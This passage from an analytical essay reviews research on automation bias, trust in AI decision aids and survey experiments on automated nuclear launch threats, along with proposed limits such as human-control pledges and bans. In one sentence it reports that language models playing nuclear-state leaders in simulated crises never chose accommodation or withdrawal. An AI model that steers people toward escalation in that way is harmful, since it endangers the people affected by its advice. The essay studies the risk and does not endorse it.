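rounds with AI advice. The paper analyzes 1,592, which suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets were right more often in practice (77% against 52%), so this would inflate their figure more. They may actually have been less averse than the public.

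The result on automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their regression, a person's AI background did not significantly predict automation bias once they controlled for whether the person was at West Point. Something else about the cadets might explain the difference, such as how the academy selects them or what it teaches about decision-making in general. The cadets were volunteers, and only 20 of their rounds involved automation bias.

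The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. But they attribute part of the cadets' stronger AI background to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. A new survey of civilians of the same age would separate the effect of West Point from that of the later survey date.

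### Does trust pass through three stages?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes that trust in a technology develops in three stages. At first people expect too much of it, which encourages automation bias. Then, perhaps after accidents, they trust it less than its performance warrants (a trust gap). His example is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Finally, knowledge and experience bring expectations into line with performance (calibration).

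For nuclear stability, Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous, because a military might trust an algorithm with early warning before the algorithm is ready. A trust gap also carries risk, because an officer who ignored better software might miss its evidence that an alarm was false. But he adds that a small trust gap could be useful in detecting missile attacks by guarding against automation bias.

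He cites the nine-country study as evidence that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence. That fits part of his model, in which overconfidence comes first and a trust gap follows. But the survey found slight aversion among the people who knew least about AI, and overconfidence among those who knew a little more. This does not directly contradict the model, because the model describes trust in a technology over time and the survey compares people at one moment. A public with mostly superficial knowledge of AI could be overconfident overall even if its least informed members were wary. However, the survey did not follow people as they learned, so it cannot show that trust passes through stages.

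The survey also does not show a trust gap between overconfidence and calibration. The regression fitted a curve with only one bend, which could not have revealed a fall in trust followed by a recovery. In a plot of the simple averages, trust declines and then levels off, with no clear recovery.

A more basic problem is that the students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid, as people do in a trust gap, but still followed its wrong instructions, as people do in the first stage. If both can happen at once, asking people how much they trust a system will not show which stage they are in. Researchers would need to separately measure what people believe about a system and what they do with its advice, and repeat the measurements as the system improved.

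The final stage is also uncertain. The theory in the 2023 paper ended with a mature technology and stable overconfidence, whereas Horowitz's 2026 version ends with calibration. Some evidence supports the earlier version. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who use a machine that is almost always right get little practice in catching mistakes. Horowitz calls his model notional, and it is probably best read as a list of ways trust can go wrong rather than as a timetable.

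### When AI takes the decisions

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, comparing crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid and with AI that could make decisions itself. According to the school's summary, participants behaved much as usual when AI was only an aid. When it could make decisions, they hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence.

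Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found similar caution, though their experts hesitated even when AI had only analyzed intelligence. Hesitation gives people time to discover a false alarm, but in a crisis lasting minutes it could also leave the decision to the machine by default.

In a related study, Whyte gave almost 700 security and emergency professionals from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia a scenario in which a foreign government interfered in an election. In this study, AI was the attacker's tool. The VCU Wilder School reports that most participants became more hesitant when an AI program directed the attack, but a small group who thought AI could replace their profession acted recklessly. Education and experience moderated reactions to AI-assisted hackers but not to the AI-directed attack. Training in how to check an algorithm's advice, which Horowitz recommends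 and which helped Skitka's students, may therefore not prepare people for a crisis in which AI seems to be in charge.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. No people took part in the simulation, so it cannot show how people would use or resist the models' advice.

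### Outside the survey

People who have seven seconds to identify a picture are under some time pressure, and Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched answers slightly more often in harder rounds. But a watch officer may face an alarm after months without incident. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, which could have made people suspicious after a few rounds. A real warning system might be right for years before it failed, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that this would make the failure harder to catch.

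The stakes were also low. West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey, and misidentifying an aircraft harmed no one. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but fear and exhaustion could do the opposite. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

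Most security decisions also involve several people, who might notice one another's mistakes or might each assume that someone else had checked. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) used a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan to explore how an AI adviser might affect deliberations in the US National Security Council. In that scenario, members could argue about the advice and might know that an adversary had a similar system, neither of which is captured by surveys of individuals.

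Finally, military personnel do not choose freely how much to trust a machine. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could require them to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. An officer who doubted the algorithm might still follow it under orders. The Patriot crews faced a similar pressure, since their organization discouraged questioning the system. Training officers to recognize automation bias would not solve this problem unless the procedures also allowed them to refuse to follow the algorithm.

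## Experiments on automated nuclear threats, and the limits proposed

In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues noted that states could also automate their nuclear launch procedures, or threaten to, because they believe this would help them coerce opponents. Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Horowitz tested the idea on British citizens and members of parliament in *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

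### Throwing away the steering wheel

A nuclear threat against a state with a secure second-strike capability is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear blackmail usually fails for this reason. Strategist Thomas Schelling thought nuclear brinkmanship could still work, because the opponent might give way rather than accept a growing risk of war.

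The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists driver A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If A throws the steering wheel out of the window, A can no longer swerve. If B sees this, B can only choose between swerving, which loses 1, and crashing, which loses 100, so B swerves and A wins.

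B does not have to be certain that the wheel is gone. If B thinks A will drive on with probability $q$, swerving is better when

$$-q > (1-q) - 100q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > 0.01$$

So a 1% chance is enough when little is at stake. If winning and losing are worth 20 and −20 instead of 1 and −1, B should swerve only if $q$ is above 20%. A threat that would make a government give up a minor demand might therefore not make it abandon an ally.

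Leaders can give up some control over a nuclear launch by putting missiles on hair-trigger alert, letting junior commanders launch, or staking their reputation on a public threat. But in each case a person must still choose to fire, and that person may refuse. A computer won't refuse unless someone programs it to. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." People would still have to build an automated launch system, switch it on and leave it on.

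Horowitz had raised an objection to this argument in *When Speed Kills*. An enemy cannot see software, so a leader could hand control to an automated system without the opponent noticing. The leader would then have lost control without gaining any influence over the opponent. Leaders could also bluff by announcing a system that does not exist. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have worked as a visible surrender of control.

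### A Russian invasion of Estonia

Historical evidence on automated threats is scarce, and the evidence on ordinary nuclear threats is hard to interpret. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) that the debate has neglected strategic selection, which broadly means that leaders choose which threats to make and which crises to enter. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning threats at random, although it cannot show which leaders would make them.

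Schwartz and Horowitz set their scenario in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. The public respondents first read an ambiguous threat. Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one of two explicit threats to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign of such an attack. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch the weapon if Russian early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

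After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether Britain should take part in the attack. After the explicit threats, they also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

Study 1, in September 2023, had 800 respondents. The automated version included a sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence and the matching one about Putin from Study 2, because a real system might include an override. Study 2 surveyed about 1,060 people in February 2024. Study 3 used the same milder wording with 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Because this sample was small, the researchers showed each MP both explicit threats, in random order.

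The table gives the effect of automation, comparing the two explicit threats.

| | Study 1: public | Study 2: public | Study 3: MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Support for attacking anyway | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower, significant |
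| Perceived chance of accidental use if NATO holds back | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

In Study 1, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled one. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz put the effect on the threat's credibility among the public at over 13 points. They don't say which study this figure comes from, but it is probably Study 2, because they describe a sample of more than 1,000.

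Responses also changed when the threat became explicit. In Study 1, 35% of respondents thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, and 56% did after the explicit one. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%, though many people were still willing to defend Estonia. Everyone read the ambiguous version first, so part of the change could come from answering the same questions twice.

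Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make the public see Russia as more threatening, favor more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament, but they found no significant effect on any of these. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat had already shifted opinion about as much as it could. If so, a government that has decided to make such a threat would face little additional public hostility for automating it.

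### Why did the MPs back down?

The MPs thought the automated threat was about as likely to be carried out as the non-automated one, but fewer of them wanted to defy it. The difference was 9 percentage points, or about ten of the 117 MPs, and the average shift was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The result is statistically significant ($p \approx 0.02$), but the experiment should be repeated with a larger group before anyone relies on it.

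Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and this uncertainty may have made some of them more cautious. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. MPs were not asked how sure they were of their estimates or what they expected voters to accept, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

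The steering-wheel argument, that people back down because the threat has made defiance more dangerous than giving way, does not explain the result well. On average, the MPs estimated that defying the human-controlled threat instead of holding back would raise the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points (from 26.3% to 38.5%), and that defying the automated threat would raise it by about 11 points (from 28.2% to 39.1%). On these figures, automation gave them no additional reason to back down.

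The public's answers in Study 1 raise a similar problem. Automation increased the perceived danger by 12.3 points if NATO attacked and by over 13 points if it did not, so it barely changed how much riskier attacking seemed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could help the threatening state by encouraging its opponent to back down. That makes sense if Russia switches the system off once NATO backs down. But if the system stays on, NATO has given up Estonia and still faces the risk of an accident.

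### Proving that the wheel is gone

Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the launch system was on. The experiment therefore assumes that the threatened side can verify the automation, which removes Horowitz's 2019 objection. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare strong forms of both threats, and they leave the effect of uncertainty to future research.

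Even so, the MPs do not seem to have fully accepted what they read. They put the chance of nuclear use after a NATO attack at 39%, but it should be close to 100% if a working system is on and will fire when it detects such an attack. They may have expected the system to fail or Putin to override it, or they may have doubted that he would let a computer decide. Real governments would have more reason for doubt, because their intelligence would rarely be so clear.

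The two versions also differ in more than who controls the launch, because in the automated one Putin makes another public announcement and takes another step that intelligence confirms. People might read both as signs of resolve, whatever they think about computers controlling a launch. A fairer comparison would have Putin take an equally drastic step that kept people in charge, such as giving a local commander authority to launch.

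In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that proving automation would be hard. A state would not share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, states also have an incentive to bluff, which should make everyone more skeptical. But they list several things that could make a claim more believable:

- AI has advanced so quickly that automated launch now seems technically possible.
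- A leader who is losing a war, or who distrusts the army, might plausibly take the risk.
- A public announcement puts the leader's reputation at stake, and being caught in a bluff would weaken later threats.
- Spies or intercepted messages might confirm the claim.

According to the journal article, the state could also demonstrate or test the system. A test would show that the system can work, but not that it is switched on during a crisis.

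Their main reply is that a threat can work without being fully believed. They say the survey suggests that a reasonable chance that the system is on might be enough to make a government consider backing down. The chicken example shows why this could be true, but the survey did not vary how sure people were that the system was on. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, someone who thought there was a 30% chance of that would raise their estimate of nuclear use by less than 4 points, instead of 12.3. The effect might shrink less, since uncertainty is itself frightening, but nobody has measured this.

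It is also unclear how much results from the public matter for a decision that a few leaders would make. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that public opinion constrains leaders, and *Atomic Responsiveness* offers some support for this in nuclear policy. In its experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials, high public support for a nuclear strike made participants more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear adversary. But that experiment varied support for using nuclear weapons, and voters might influence leaders differently when the choice is whether to abandon an ally.

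Together, the three studies give good evidence that the British public finds a confirmed automated threat more believable. They give much weaker evidence that such a threat would make a government back down. A leader might still make one in the mistaken belief that it would work.

### Promises of human control

The most direct limit is a promise that people will decide whether to launch, like the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024. France and Britain made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made such a promise, but Russia, the state in the experiment, has not.

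The Biden-Xi statement is informal, and Biden has since left office. An interviewer on a Lawfare podcast said that Donald Trump had not rescinded it "as far as we know." Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association sees a growing international consensus on this principle but no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding states to account. He urged Trump and Xi to start talks on the subject at their September 2026 summit.

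The lack of definitions is a practical problem. The Soviet Union could have claimed that Perimeter's duty officers kept a human in the loop. A pledge would need to specify who must decide, with what information and how much time. Otherwise a state could keep the pledge by having a junior officer approve whatever the computer recommends, which would be a poor safeguard because of automation bias.

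AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) is more skeptical of the pledge, arguing that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered giving up the decision. It adds that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power with a machine. The commentary cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Soviet leaders apparently rejected a fully automatic Perimeter, which partly supports this argument.

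But a leader who wants to frighten an opponent only has to appear to give up control. If leaders are as unwilling to delegate as the commentary claims, most announcements of automated launch would be bluffs. Opponents would then have good reason to ignore them, which would be dangerous in the rare case where the announcement was true.

### A ban, and who would sign it

Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding ban on automated launch that covers more nuclear-armed states and that each signatory writes into domestic law. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a system that needs human approval to launch and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code, which a government could change after the inspection. Secrecy also makes it hard for a state to prove whether or not it has automated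 its launch.

A ban could still do some good without verification. It would make open threats of automation more damaging to the leader who made them, because announcing such a system would mean admitting to breaking a treaty. This matters particularly for coercion, since a state cannot coerce anyone with a secret system. A ban would do less about a secret system built to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that states announce in advance that they would impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any country that intelligence shows to be building one. Kimball proposes regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

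A ban on automatic nuclear launch might attract mainly the states least likely to automate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that a state worried about losing its leaders at machine speed may think the benefits of an automatic trigger outweigh the risks. The United States gives up little by promising human control, because its submarines could retaliate anyway. A state with a few vulnerable missiles would give up a way to ensure that it could retaliate at all, and it could not check whether its rivals were keeping the same promise.

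### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz also proposes confidence-building measures, which are information exchanges, notifications or rules of conduct meant to prevent unintended war. Rivals can agree on these more easily than on arms control, since both sides want to avoid such a war. Sixty countries have endorsed one example, a US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy.

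Horowitz's more specific proposal is an autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under that agreement, the two countries notified each other and shared information to reduce misunderstandings about what ships were doing in contested waters. He thinks it lowered the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. The new agreement would encourage states to share information about autonomous systems, especially those in the field, so that a rival would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

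The agreement could help a government convince an enemy that a software failure was an accident, because a notice sent before anything went wrong would be more believable than an explanation invented afterwards. But it would rely on trust, since nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. A government could also use the agreement to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. Horowitz expects it to work best in peacetime. His experiment with Lin-Greenberg suggests that even a believable notice might not prevent retaliation.

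States may also hesitate to share information that exposes their capabilities or helps a rival build more reliable weapons. Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would resemble permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, because these improve safety without making the weapon more powerful. He admits that the AI equivalent is unclear. In November 2026, The Science Diplomat reported that states meeting in Geneva had agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons but had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

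### More secure arsenals

If insecure states are the most likely to automate, making their arsenals more secure should make them less inclined to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz call stronger second-strike forces the surest way for nuclear-armed states to protect themselves against an automated threat. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should build its own Dead Hand because they feared that faster weapons would leave American leaders too little time to respond. More survivable forces and communications would address part of that concern without automating the launch.

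This remedy is harder to apply to a rival. The United States can protect its own submarines, but it is unlikely to help North Korea hide its missiles. It could avoid threatening those missiles, but it would then give up some ability to destroy them in a war.

More secure arsenals also do little to prevent coercion. A state turns to the steering-wheel strategy because its opponent can retaliate, which makes an ordinary nuclear threat hard to believe. If both sides' arsenals become more secure, neither side has much need for automated retaliation, but a state that wants to seize territory may have more reason to make its threats look automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz partly accept this, saying secure forces would reduce the incentive to automate "at least for defensive purposes." They therefore want NATO governments to use war games to prepare for an automated threat, and say the best response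 would depend on how credible the threat was and how much the territory mattered.
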